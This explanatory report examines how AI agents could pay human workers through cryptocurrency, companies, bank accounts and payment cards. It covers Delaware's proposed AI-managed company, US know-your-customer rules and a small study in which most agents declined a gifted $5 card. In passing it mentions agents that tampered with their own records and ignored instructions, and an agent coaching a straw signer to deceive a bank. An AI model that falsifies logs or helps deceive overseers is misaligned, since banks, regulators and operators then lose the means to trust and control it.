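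The parties in the table might not learn that the payer is an AI. But an investigator could follow the ledger from the contractor back to the agent's wallet, and from there to the first exchange, which would have the operator's name. There would be no such trail if the operator had paid in cash.

The ledger also lets the contractor check, before she accepts, how much the agent's address holds and what it has paid to other addresses, which she couldn't do with a bank account. If the wallet contains $50,000, she may decide to ask for more than $25. The balance doesn't guarantee payment, because the agent could move the money while she is taking the photograph. An agent with no reputation could reassure her by paying in advance, but it would then risk her not turning up.

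A payer's past transactions can cause trouble for the people it pays. FATF describes a licensed payment firm in Singapore that looked one step back along the ledger from two of its wallets, which had received about $6.15 million in stablecoins from a third wallet. That third wallet had earlier received $200,000 from one connected with terrorist financing, and the stablecoin's issuer had put it on a deny-list. An exchange might not look closely at a single $25 deposit, but it could question a contractor about her employer if the same AI agent paid her every week.

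### Does cryptocurrency remove the need for identity?

An AI system can hold and send cryptocurrency as long as it or its operator holds the key and the coin's issuer has no reason to intervene. Banks make both holding and sending money hard for software.

Obtaining coins without an identity is harder but possible. An agent could earn USDC by selling a service through x402, or receive a gift, as Truth Terminal did when Marc Andreessen sent it bitcoin. Neither requires an exchange account. If such an agent paid the contractor, the trail in the example would lead to the agent's customer or donor, who might know nothing about the job. But sales and gifts are unreliable, so an agent that needs a steady supply of coins will probably get them from an operator with a bank account.

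The claim is weakest when it comes to spending. Most workers owe rent in ordinary money, so a worker paid in coins has to convert them to dollars. To do that, she has to show her passport to an exchange, even though her employer hasn't had to identify itself to anyone. Some people would find this unfair, and many would find it a nuisance for $25. RentAHuman later added card payments, which suggests that coins alone did not suit everyone on the platform.

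There are people who take coins and never cash them in through a regulated firm. FATF cites assessments that North Korean entities use the stablecoin USDT in deals for military equipment and for copper used in munitions. These traders have a strong reason to avoid banks. FATF admits that it has little data on how often ordinary buyers and sellers do the same. If shops and landlords began to take stablecoins directly, workers would have less need of exchanges, and an agent could pay them without either side being identified. (Long-term staff are a different matter, since the American tax office treats wages in cryptocurrency like other wages.)

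Workers also risk being robbed. FATF reports recruitment scams in which criminals used fake profiles and deepfake video interviews to win people's trust, then persuaded them to install malware or give access to their wallets. The victims lost more than $1 million. Workers are likely to be at least as wary of an honest agent that offers to pay in cryptocurrency as people were of Luna.

### Who owns the coins?

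Whoever holds the secret key can spend the coins without owning them, just as a burglar with the key to a safe can take money that belongs to somebody else. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that, according to the law firm Gamma Law, an AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability under current US law.

If an operator buys USDC and lets an agent spend it, the operator owns the coins until the agent pays them to somebody. Coins that the agent earns probably belong to the operator too, much as a vending machine's takings belong to whoever runs it. If the agent stole the coins, the victims have a claim to them. Ownership of a gift is less clear. Somebody who sends bitcoin to a chatbot may mean it for the chatbot, but the law does not recognise a chatbot as a recipient, so a court would have to decide whether the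 donor had given the money to the operator or to nobody.

The contractor's position is better once she has been paid. Under the commercial code in many US states, someone who accepts digital assets as payment in good faith, without knowing of anyone else's claim, can generally keep them. This could protect her even if the agent's coins turned out to be stolen.

If the agent does not pay the worker for completed work, she needs a person or company to sue, because a court cannot order software to hand over a wallet key. A court can order a stablecoin issuer to freeze the agent's balance, and some issuers can cancel frozen coins and issue new ones to somebody else, so money in USDC is easier to recover than money in bitcoin. But a lawsuit to recover $25 would cost far more than that, and she would first have to find out who operated the agent.

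## Can an AI system have a company of its own?

A company is a legal person, so it can owe wages, which software cannot. An AI agent that controlled a company could make contracts in the company's name, and its workers could sue the company.

### Manfred and Aineko LLC

In May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company in Ohio, Aineko LLC, by itself. Nijkerk (2026) reported this as ClawBank's claim in *The Protocol*, a newsletter of the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk.

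Claw Times reports that Manfred filled in Form SS-4, the IRS application for an EIN, on the agency's website and received the number in seconds, then opened an insured bank account and created a self-custody wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies. The site says no human told Manfred what to do at any step. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, was more careful, telling CoinDesk that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had done this before. Gadget Review writes in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* that Manfred "purportedly" managed it.

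The evidence is therefore the word of a developer with a product to promote. It is plausible, though, that an AI system could handle the paperwork. Andon Labs' agent Mona filed tax-registration papers for its café in Stockholm, and an American company form is shorter. Ohio requires the company's name, a local agent to receive legal papers and a signature, but not the owners' names. Whose names went on the forms matters more than whether an AI system could fill them in.

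Every EIN applicant except a government body must name a "responsible party", which since May 2019 has had to be a human and not another company. This is the individual who ultimately owns or controls the business, and the applicant must give that person's own tax number. The IRS does not accept a nominee, someone with limited authority who stands in while the company is being set up. If the responsible party changes, the company must report it within 60 days.

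If Aineko LLC has a valid EIN, the application lists a person's name and tax number. Conder is the obvious candidate, though it could be someone else involved in the project. Manfred may well have typed in the details.

| Step | What it requires of a human |
|---|---|
| Registering the LLC in Ohio | A signature, and a person or firm in the state to receive legal papers |
| Getting an EIN | A responsible party with a personal tax number |
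| Opening a bank account | People behind the company whom the bank can identify |
| Creating a self-custody wallet | Nothing |

The insurance on the bank account does not change this. Deposit insurance repays customers if the bank fails, and it is not evidence of who the customer is.

If the responsible party can overrule Manfred, the agent is acting in its operator's name, as Luna does at the shop in San Francisco. If the human has given up control, an applicant can't complete the form truthfully, because it requires the name of the individual who controls the company and has no option for stating that none does. An honest applicant can therefore get an EIN for a company that an AI agent runs, but not for one that an AI agent ultimately controls.

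### An LLC with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that the human could leave the company once the papers were filed. His argument relies on the operating agreement, the contract that governs how an LLC runs. American law gives members great freedom over its terms. Bayern's argument, which he developed in later work, goes roughly as follows.

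1. A human forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The human adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The human transfers the program to the LLC.
4. The human resigns, and the agreement stays in force.

For most practical purposes, the program would have a company of its own, because the LLC would be a legal person with no human left to overrule the program. The program itself would still not be a legal person.

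The first three steps are fairly safe. An owner may tell her company to follow an accountant's advice on everything, and she could probably do the same with a program. But as long as she remains a member, she can amend the agreement. Only the fourth step makes the program's control permanent, and the rules on dissolution are an obstacle to that step.

The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted with changes, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern noticed that this rule is not among those the act says an operating agreement cannot change. On his reading, the agreement could say that the LLC continues without members.

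The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that existing LLC law does not give AI systems the equivalent of personhood and that courts would not read it that way. In New York, much can depend on how one clause is read. The state's statute dissolves an LLC that has no members, "provided that, unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement", the LLC may continue if the last member's representative agrees to this within 180 days. The words about the operating agreement are part of the exception, so the more natural reading is that an agreement can change the exception but not the rule that an LLC without members dissolves, although a reader on Bayern's side takes those words as permission to do without members. New York also defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons.

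Scherer seems to have the stronger argument under New York law, while the model law's wording is more favorable to Bayern. Even under the model law, a judge would have to accept that a legislature created companies without people by leaving an item off a list. No court is known to have ruled on an LLC that is controlled by software and has no members.

Even if a memberless LLC survived, it would have trouble doing business. It could not name a responsible party to the IRS or tell a bank who was behind it, so it might legally exist but be unable to run a payroll. Cryptocurrency would help it pay contractors, but not file their tax forms.

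A variant avoids the dissolution rule by having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member. This runs into the same problems with the IRS and the bank, because neither company's ownership can be traced to a human.

Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument and treated it as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-run companies is greatest, partly because nobody can imprison a program. A company would also give the program an identity under which it could trade without revealing that it was a program. LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. They often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another jurisdiction. Jurisdictions also compete for registration fees, so one state could welcome software-controlled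 companies even if another banned them.

The part about competition between states has held up better than the part about crime, which is speculative. Banks and stablecoin issuers could still freeze a criminal program's money.

Bayern's scheme works around the rule that software cannot be a member, but lawmakers could also change that rule. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2024) argues that the law could make an AI system a legal person, as it once did with business firms, and that the system could then serve as a director, manager or member. An LLC with an AI system as a member would not be memberless, so the dissolution rule would not apply. However, Rhee is writing about future systems with self-awareness, and no American state has allowed an AI system to be a member of any company.

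### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is the legal home of more companies than any other US state, and its government wants to keep that position. According to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), a subcommittee began work on a trial of AI agents in corporate governance after the legislature passed a resolution on the subject. In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware.

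Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a legal entity that an AI agent manages. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, presented the plan to a wider public in July with John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, a firm that turns laws into instructions for AI systems. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that giving an autonomous system a legal form makes its conduct visible and gives victims an entity to bring claims against.

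An AIC could sue and be sued, own property and do anything necessary for its stated purpose, which could be any lawful one except banking. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do. Asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but doubted that anyone would try.

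The AI agent would be the AIC's manager and could act for it, so a contract the agent made would bind the company. The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action. If an AIC had no AI agent, its owner would have to appoint a new one within 30 days and run the business until then.

Under the draft, the AIC belongs to a single member, not to the AI agent. The member must be a human or a Delaware company. The AIC itself owns the assets, although WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* describes the agent as having a type of legal personhood and being able to own assets. The member chooses the agent, may alter its training and abilities, and can dissolve the AIC at any time. The member then receives any remaining money.

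The draft also blocks Bayern's route. An AIC would dissolve as soon as it had no member, and the operating agreement could not change this. The model law's list does not include this restriction. One AIC also could not be the member of another, so two AICs could not own each other. An ordinary Delaware LLC could still be the member, so the effect of these rules would depend on who owned or controlled that LLC.

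### Admission to the trial

AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members, including Delaware's Secretary of State, Attorney General and Chief Justice, would decide who gets in. The Chief Justice's role is unusual because the Chief Justice's court might later hear appeals about companies the committee admitted.

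Applicants would have to describe their plans, the risks and how they would wind the business down. They would also have to name a human contact, disclose any criminal convictions of their key personnel and swear that they could shut the AI agent down. The administrator could suspend a participant or order an AIC dissolved on reasonable suspicion that it was about to break the law, and no court could review the decision under the state's usual procedures.

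According to accounts of the plan, a human or a company could be the member. The company chapter of the Delaware General Assembly draft also allows either, but the sandbox chapter admits only entities organised in Delaware and says that an entity "does not include an individual". During the trial, someone who wanted an AIC would first have to form an ordinary company to own it.

Someone trying to find the human behind an AIC might not find a name on its public certificate. The certificate would name the member and could contain only a short list of items. If the member was an LLC, no human owner's name need appear. The application would give the state more information, but it would not be a public record. The AIC's registered agent, the local firm that receives its legal papers, would have the name and contact details of a human who represents the member.

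The registered agent is also the check in the bill that relies most on a physical presence. It would have to represent more than 50 companies that are not AICs, follow Delaware's rules on verifying the people whose details it held, and keep an office in the state, not just a mail-forwarding address, with a human manager generally present. These requirements would make it hard for an AI agent to set up a false registered agent of its own.

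### Could an AIC hire anyone?

Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC would have to disclose who owns it, that the State of Delaware does not endorse it, when the trial will end and where to complain. When the agent Bengt wanted its gym assembled, it told the assembler, Vadim, much less than that.

However, the draft also defines a counterparty as an entity, which leaves out individuals, and it lets participants test their innovation only with a counterparty. Read literally, this would stop an AIC from dealing with Vadim unless he worked through a company of his own. Hiring him to assemble a gym could be read as falling outside the test, but then the AIC would not owe him the disclosures either, because he would not be a counterparty. This may be a drafting mistake, since the disclosures also mention consumer protection, which exists mainly for individuals. It would be worth fixing, because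 a self-employed worker needs the disclosures more than a company with a lawyer does.

An AIC that hired staff directly would still need a human to satisfy the federal rules for employers, because the Delaware committee could exempt it only from Delaware's rules. It could avoid this problem by hiring through a marketplace or a staffing company, since both are legal entities.

The annual tax of $1,000 would be a small obstacle. It would pay for 40 jobs at RentAHuman's median of $25.

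### Who pays when it goes wrong?

Zeberkiewicz said the reason to join the trial would be to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. Patibanda-Sanchez told Bloomberg Law, in a remark quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, "We're not trying to shield liability", and added that the aim was to define where liability lands. Both descriptions are accurate, because the AIC would bear the liability, which would shield the member.

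An ordinary LLC already protects its owner from the company's debts. But if Luna's negligence injured a customer, the customer's lawyer might argue that Andon Labs was responsible because Luna was simply its tool. The draft would rule out this argument against an AIC's member, provided that the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. The member would still be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or for letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its purpose.

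The draft would make it easier to prove a case against the AIC itself. It would presume that an AI agent knew any fact it held or could work out, and that it intended the consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. A lawyer suing over a pyramid scheme that an agent ran through hired strangers would not have to show what went on inside the model. The presumption of knowledge would be very broad, because a model trained on much of the internet can work out a great many facts. But *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the Canadian law firm Fasken, says it is uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

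How much a victim could collect is less clear than either side of the debate suggests. An AIC would be adequately capitalised only if it could pay its debts as they fell due, had enough capital for its business, and had assets greater than its liabilities plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set. If the minimum were $50,000, an AIC with $80,000 in cash and no debts would pass. If its agent's carelessness then caused $500,000 of damage, the AIC would need more than $550,000 in assets to pass again, over $470,000 more than it had.

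One section of the Delaware General Assembly draft requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. On this reading, the member would have to supply the $470,000 and would have little limited liability. Under another section, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. On that reading, the victim would get at most $80,000. The drafters presumably meant the second reading, but a court would have to reconcile the two sections to decide whether the victim could recover the other $420,000.

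Critics assume that the liability shield would hold up in court. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports a warning from Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, about an "overly generous liability shield" without good reason. Fasken raises the possibility of compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the parent company. Insurance looks like the simplest fix, because it would cover the victim in the example however a court read the bill, and the insurer would have its own reasons to monitor the AI agent.

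A company is restrained by more than money. As Fasken points out, human managers can lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, and many have a conscience. An AI agent has none of these at stake in the usual way. The member does have something to lose, which is a reason to prefer a real business as the member over an empty LLC.

### Can anyone trust the log?

The trial would depend heavily on the agent's own records. Fasken describes a system in which the AI agent must check each planned action against limits coded into it. The June draft does not include this check. It requires a signed record of every action and leaves the rest to rules the committee may adopt.

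Fasken also asks how officials could rely on a log that the agent could tamper with, given recent incidents in which agents manipulated records and ignored instructions. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware subcommittee, thinks people are confusing two kinds of sandbox. The incidents involved sealed computing environments, while Delaware's sandbox would be a set of legal rules. He told WHYY that abandoning the legal sandbox over those incidents would be like scrapping the fire code because a fire got through a wall.

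An agent that keeps the only log may be able to edit it. The member, the bank and the counterparties would all have their own records, and the trial would be much more informative if somebody compared them with the agent's. Even an honest agent might keep a poor log. Luna, for example, lost a rota and an attendance policy without trying to deceive officials.

### Is the new company needed?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI-run commerce is coming regardless, and will move offshore or onto anonymous networks if the United States provides no accountable way to conduct it. Critics call this a false choice. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem".

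The shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm support the critics' view. Both have an AI manager inside an ordinary company, and neither one's problems came from the AI lacking a legal form of its own. The offshore argument also has a weakness, because someone who wants a company that no human can stop will not apply to a committee that requires an owner, a human contact and a means of shutting the agent down. The people most likely to join the sandbox are those who would have behaved reasonably outside it. The state may still learn something from them, which is the best argument for a trial, but it would learn little about the companies that worried LoPucki.

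Delaware also has a financial incentive. Registration fees and taxes from more than two million companies bring it over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez said in June that a new kind of company could be "a huge benefit" to that income. At $1,000 each, it would take 20,000 AICs to increase it by one per cent. LoPucki's prediction that jurisdictions would compete for algorithmic companies seems to be holding up, although the form Delaware is using to compete always has an owner.

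The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* draws on the article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez. One leads the firm behind the partnership that is developing the framework, and the other would sit on the committee that admits companies to it. The plan's main selling point is transparency, but the Department of State would not tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what agreements existed between them.

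### Where the bill stands

No AIC exists, and none can until the bill passes. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that in a letter dated 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Meyer for documents about the plan by 9 November. Comer was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts and that insiders could use it to lock out competitors.

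Comer's inquiry may not continue in its present form after 2026. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027. They will then choose the committee's chair, and could drop the inquiry or pursue it for their own reasons.

At the end of November, Fasken reported that the bill was waiting for the Delaware legislature to return in January. Because the bill would impose a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators. State senator Stephanie Hansen has said recent incidents with AI agents give her "a lot of pause". If the bill passes, the trial would start within six months. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the Act would expire after three years unless lawmakers extended it.

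### States that rule out AI personhood

Other states, by contrast, have denied AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Much of the attention behind these laws was on rivers and animals, which campaigners elsewhere have tried to make legal persons.

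These bans would not stop most of what this section has described, because a law that says software is not a person does not settle who may give a company its instructions. Aineko LLC is itself a legal person, so Manfred does not need to be one. The same is true of Bayern's memberless company.

Delaware's AIC is a slightly harder case. It is a company with a human or corporate owner, so an Idaho court could treat it like any other out-of-state company. But the draft defines "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. A defendant sued by an AIC in Idaho might argue that this amounts to AI personhood, but the argument would probably fail because the plaintiff would be the AIC, not its manager.

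House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in September 2025, is aimed more directly at companies. It would deny AI systems personhood and forbid them to own property or serve as a company's director, officer or manager. Such a law would apply to the role Manfred claims in its home state. It could still be hard to enforce, because if a human signed as manager and always followed an agent's advice, the company's registration would look like any other small business's.

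A Delaware law that took effect on 23 April 2026 bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding a licence as a nurse or physician, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An AIC that ran a clinic would therefore need human staff for the medical work unless the committee exempted it, and the agency responsible for the rule could veto the exemption.

### What the registries check

All of these laws depend on somebody being able to tell who controls a company, which has become harder in the United States. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to make most small companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there with a duty to report. An LLC formed in Ohio in 2026 therefore had no report to file.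 Under the original rule, Aineko LLC would have had to name a human owner or controller to the government, though not to the public.

Britain has gone the other way. Its companies register, Companies House, used to accept almost anything people typed in. In 2013 a businessman registered a company that listed the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director without Cable's knowledge. He said he wanted to show how easy it was, and a court later convicted him. An AI agent could have registered a company in the same way, with any name as its director.

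British law requires every company to have at least one human director. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity, usually by matching their face to a passport or other document, and existing directors were given a year to do the same. People with significant control, which usually means those with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, must also verify their identity. An AI agent therefore cannot register a company in Britain with an invented person as its director.

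The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Its common definition of a beneficial owner is a person who holds 25 per cent or more of a company or controls it by other means. A company that cannot find such a person has to explain why and name its senior managers instead. Although this rule was not written for AI, it would fit a company like Bayern's, which would have to state that nobody owned or controlled it and name any humans who managed it.

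| Company | Human who must be named | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio LLC | A responsible party, to the IRS only | The IRS compares the name with the tax number |
| British company | A director, and anyone with significant control | Companies House or a firm it has authorised |
| EU company from July 2027 | The beneficial owner, or else the senior managers | The national register |
| Delaware AIC, if the bill passes | A contact for the application and a representative of the member | The sandbox committee and the registered agent |

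The British check is the strictest of these for an agent working alone because it requires a human face, but a paid or deceived director could pass it as easily as an honest one.

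## Can an AI system get a bank account or a payment card?

In the United States, a bank usually asks a new company harder questions than the state that registers it does. Ohio, for example, does not ask who owns an LLC, but the bank has to ask, and has to monitor the account once it is open. An AI agent can fill in the bank's forms, as it can for registration, but the bank has to check the people named on them.

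### Opening the account

Before a bank opens an account for a company, it must collect the company's name, a physical address and a taxpayer number, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If the company has applied for a taxpayer number called an EIN, the bank may open the account first and collect the number later. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify the details, either from documents such as certified articles of incorporation or by checking them against another source, such as a credit agency. It must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. If it can't, its own written procedures determine whether it refuses the account, closes it or reports the matter.

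When an AI agent fills in a bank's account application for a company, the company is the customer. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, covers the case in which an agent, in the legal sense, opens an account for another person. The bank must identify that other person, who is the customer. The same approach works when the agent is software.

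Under FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the bank must also identify every individual who owns 25 per cent or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. This comes to between one and five people. Indirect ownership counts, so someone who owns 60 per cent of a firm that owns half of the company has a 30 per cent share, and the company must name her.

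If five partners each own 20 per cent of a company, they all fall below the threshold, but the company still has to name one human who runs it. FinCEN expects this person to be a high-level official with access to information about the company's daily business. Bayern's memberless LLC could not meet this requirement. The rule is also written for a human to answer, because the individual who opens the account has to certify that the answers are accurate.

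The weak point is that the bank does not have to investigate whether the people a company names really own or run it. The bank must verify that each person exists and is who the company says, and a photocopy of a driving licence can be enough. FinCEN tells companies not to name "nominees" or "straw men", but a bank may rely on what the company tells it unless it has reason to doubt the information. The retired neighbour in the earlier example, who signs for a shop that somebody else runs, could pass by sending in a copy of her licence.

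### What changed in 2026

Before May 2018, banks did not have to know who owned their corporate customers. From then on, they had to identify the owners, or at least reconfirm them, each time a company opened another account. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order dated 13 February, lets banks identify the owners once, when a company opens its first account. They must do so again only if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or if their own risk procedures require it.

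Suppose a founder opens a bank account for a company she runs herself, and a year later leaves every decision to an AI agent. If she then opens a second account at the same bank, the bank no longer has to ask who is in charge. The old rule required it to ask, but she could have repeated her earlier answer, which would still have been true about who owned the company but false about who ran it.

On 17 November FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule itself. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* explains that the proposal keeps the 25 per cent threshold and the duty to name someone who runs the company. Banks could get owners' details from third parties, though someone at the company would still have to certify those details. Banks could no longer identify an owner by an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS gives to people who cannot get a Social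 Security number. They could ask about immigration status where other signs of risk justified it.

WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) traces these last two changes to an executive order by President Trump. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the rule would take effect 90 days after FinCEN published a final version, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). None of the changes is aimed at software or would make it harder for a front to open an account.

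### After the account is open

A bank must check whether a new customer is on the federal lists of known or suspected terrorists. Under separate sanctions law, the Treasury can penalise a bank for dealing with a sanctioned party even by mistake, so banks generally also screen customers and payments against the Treasury's wider sanctions lists. These checks compare names, so an AI agent working for an unknown company with an unknown owner would normally pass them.

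The bank also has to understand what the customer's business is, build a risk profile from that and watch for transactions that do not fit. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* sets out when a bank must report what it finds to FinCEN. The transactions must add up to at least $5,000, and the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect one of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise where it comes from or who controls it;
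- the customer is trying to get round the reporting rules;
- the payments have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The bank has 30 days to file the report, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. It must not tell the customer about the report. An operator could therefore go on letting its agent pay people without knowing that the bank had reported the agent's activity to the Treasury.

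Officials also want banks to be more selective about the risks they focus on. In April FinCEN proposed to judge banks' anti-money-laundering programmes more by results and less by process, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, welcomed the November proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). Banks that do this may spend less time on a small company that pays casual workers.

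### Twenty strangers in the first week

The rules do not limit how many people a new company may pay, and honest businesses sometimes pay twenty strangers within days of forming. For example, a street festival company might make its first payments to twenty stewards.

Twenty payments of $25, the median on RentAHuman, would total $500. That is a tenth of the $5,000 reporting threshold, although a bank may report smaller sums voluntarily. Twenty payments of $250 would reach the threshold. If each of the twenty people assembled furniture for $500, the total would be $10,000, but the bank would have to report it only if something about the payments was suspicious.

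The rule does not list suspicious features, so the examples in this table are inferences from its wording.

| Feature | Would look ordinary | Would probably draw review |
|---|---|---|
| The business described to the bank | An events firm that expects to hire casual staff | A software consultancy that expects to pay nobody |
| Source of the money | The owner's savings or a named investor | Deposits from many people with no connection to the business |
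| How long the money stays | Some remains for rent and next week's pay | Nearly all of it leaves within hours of arriving |
| What the payees do with it | They keep it as pay | They pass most of it on to somebody else |
| The manager's explanation | She can say what each person did | She does not recognise the names |

A new company is hard to judge because it has no past transactions, so the bank has to rely on what the company said about itself. An AI agent that hires people for a real business would mostly fall in the middle column, as a human manager would. The bank could see all twenty payments and still not learn who chose the payees. If the company hired through a marketplace, the bank might see only payments to the marketplace.

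The check in the last row is the most likely to expose a front. If the bank phones the retired neighbour and asks why she paid a stranger $300 on Wednesday, she may not know. However, the bank will phone only if something else has caught its attention, and an AI agent could already have sent her an explanation to read out.

### Meow's accounts for agents

On 8 April 2026, the San Francisco start-up Meow launched business accounts that an AI agent can operate. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* reports that an agent can apply for an account, complete the KYC checks, issue cards and pay contractors, all from a single typed instruction.

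An AI agent cannot complete the process alone, because the checks still need a human. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026), a post on Meow's website, describes the steps. The operator gives the agent a prompt, answers four questions about the company's type, state, name and beneficial owner, and then verifies their own identity through Plaid, a financial technology firm. About fifteen minutes later, the company exists and has an account and a card. Grasshopper Bank, an insured American bank, provides the banking services.

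The operator also decides what the agent may do with the money. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) states that by default agents "cannot move money unilaterally". The operator can turn types of transfer on or off and set daily and per-payment limits. Sensitive steps go through a secure link instead of the chat, and the model does not see the account number. Meow logs the agent's actions alongside human actions.

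Crawford recommends a separate LLC for each agent, owned entirely by the operator's main company. A hijacked agent could then reach only the money in its own LLC's account. The operator, not the agent, owns each LLC through the main company, and the bank needs the operator's name. The same applies to Manfred, the agent that ClawBank says opened an insured account for its own company.

Meow therefore lets an agent start using an account much sooner, but doesn't make it any easier to get one without a human. How closely that human supervises the agent depends on the settings. If an operator allowed transfers of up to $1,000 a day without approval, the agent could pay forty people $25 each every day without the operator having to review any of the payments.

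### Cards for agents

A payment card is easier to share than a bank account. Luna has a company card, and anybody can paste a card number into a chat window. This is risky for the cardholder because if the agent leaks the number, others can spend with it. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, which give the agent a restricted substitute for the card number.

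1. A bank issues a card to a customer whom it has already identified.
2. The customer registers the card for use by an agent, and the bank confirms that the request comes from her, for example with a code sent to her phone.
3. The card network creates a token, a substitute card number for that agent, and the customer sets limits on how the agent may use it.
4. The agent pays a shop with the token.
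5. The network matches the token to the card, and the bank approves or declines the payment.

The agent doesn't have to prove its identity to the bank. Its token works because the bank has already checked the customer's identity. The charge appears on her statement, and she can cancel the token without cancelling the card. If the agent leaked the token, a thief would find it much harder to use than a card number.

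Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds a mandate, a digital statement the customer signs to record what she agreed to. If she is present for the purchase, the mandate covers the exact basket and price. If not, she signs one in advance with conditions, such as a pair of running shoes for no more than $100, and the agent can buy when it finds something that meets them. The protocol covers cards and other ways to pay, including stablecoins.

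Banks have reason to expect disputes, and a mandate would help to settle them. The Miami Herald quotes a warning from the software company SAS about agents that make purchases nobody approved, such as a $900 toaster. With a mandate, the bank could check whether the customer had authorised a toaster at that price, though not whether she had read the terms before signing.

These schemes are designed for shopping. An agent could use them to hire through a marketplace that takes cards, but it would be harder to pay somebody like Vadim, who would need a way to accept card payments. Either way, the payment can be traced to a cardholder. This helps an agent that acts openly for its operator, because the shop has more reason to trust it. An agent with no operator could not enrol.

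### Eleven agents and a five-dollar card

A card is also no use to an agent that won't spend the money on it. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues tested this at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm for their paper *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*. They offered eleven agent set-ups a prepaid card with $5 on it, as a gift to spend on anything online. Each got the card number, a researcher's name as the cardholder, and a postal address.

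Seven of the eleven agents refused the card. A coding tool that ran GPT 5.1 told the researchers to freeze it and report it as exposed. Minimax 2.5 concluded that the card was stolen or fake. Claude Code found a draft of the paper in its working folder, guessed that the offer was part of a study and declined. A version of ChatGPT that can use a browser accepted the gift but then stalled. The other three agents donated the money to the Wikimedia Foundation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Médecins Sans Frontières, although the prompt had not mentioned charity.

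The paper is humorous and appeared at SIGBOVIK, an annual conference for joke research at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers note that one $5 donation took fifteen minutes of a postdoc's time, worth about $10. The payments were real, but eleven runs are too few to support conclusions about any model. Each set-up was also run only once, so we can't tell whether an agent would do the same thing twice.

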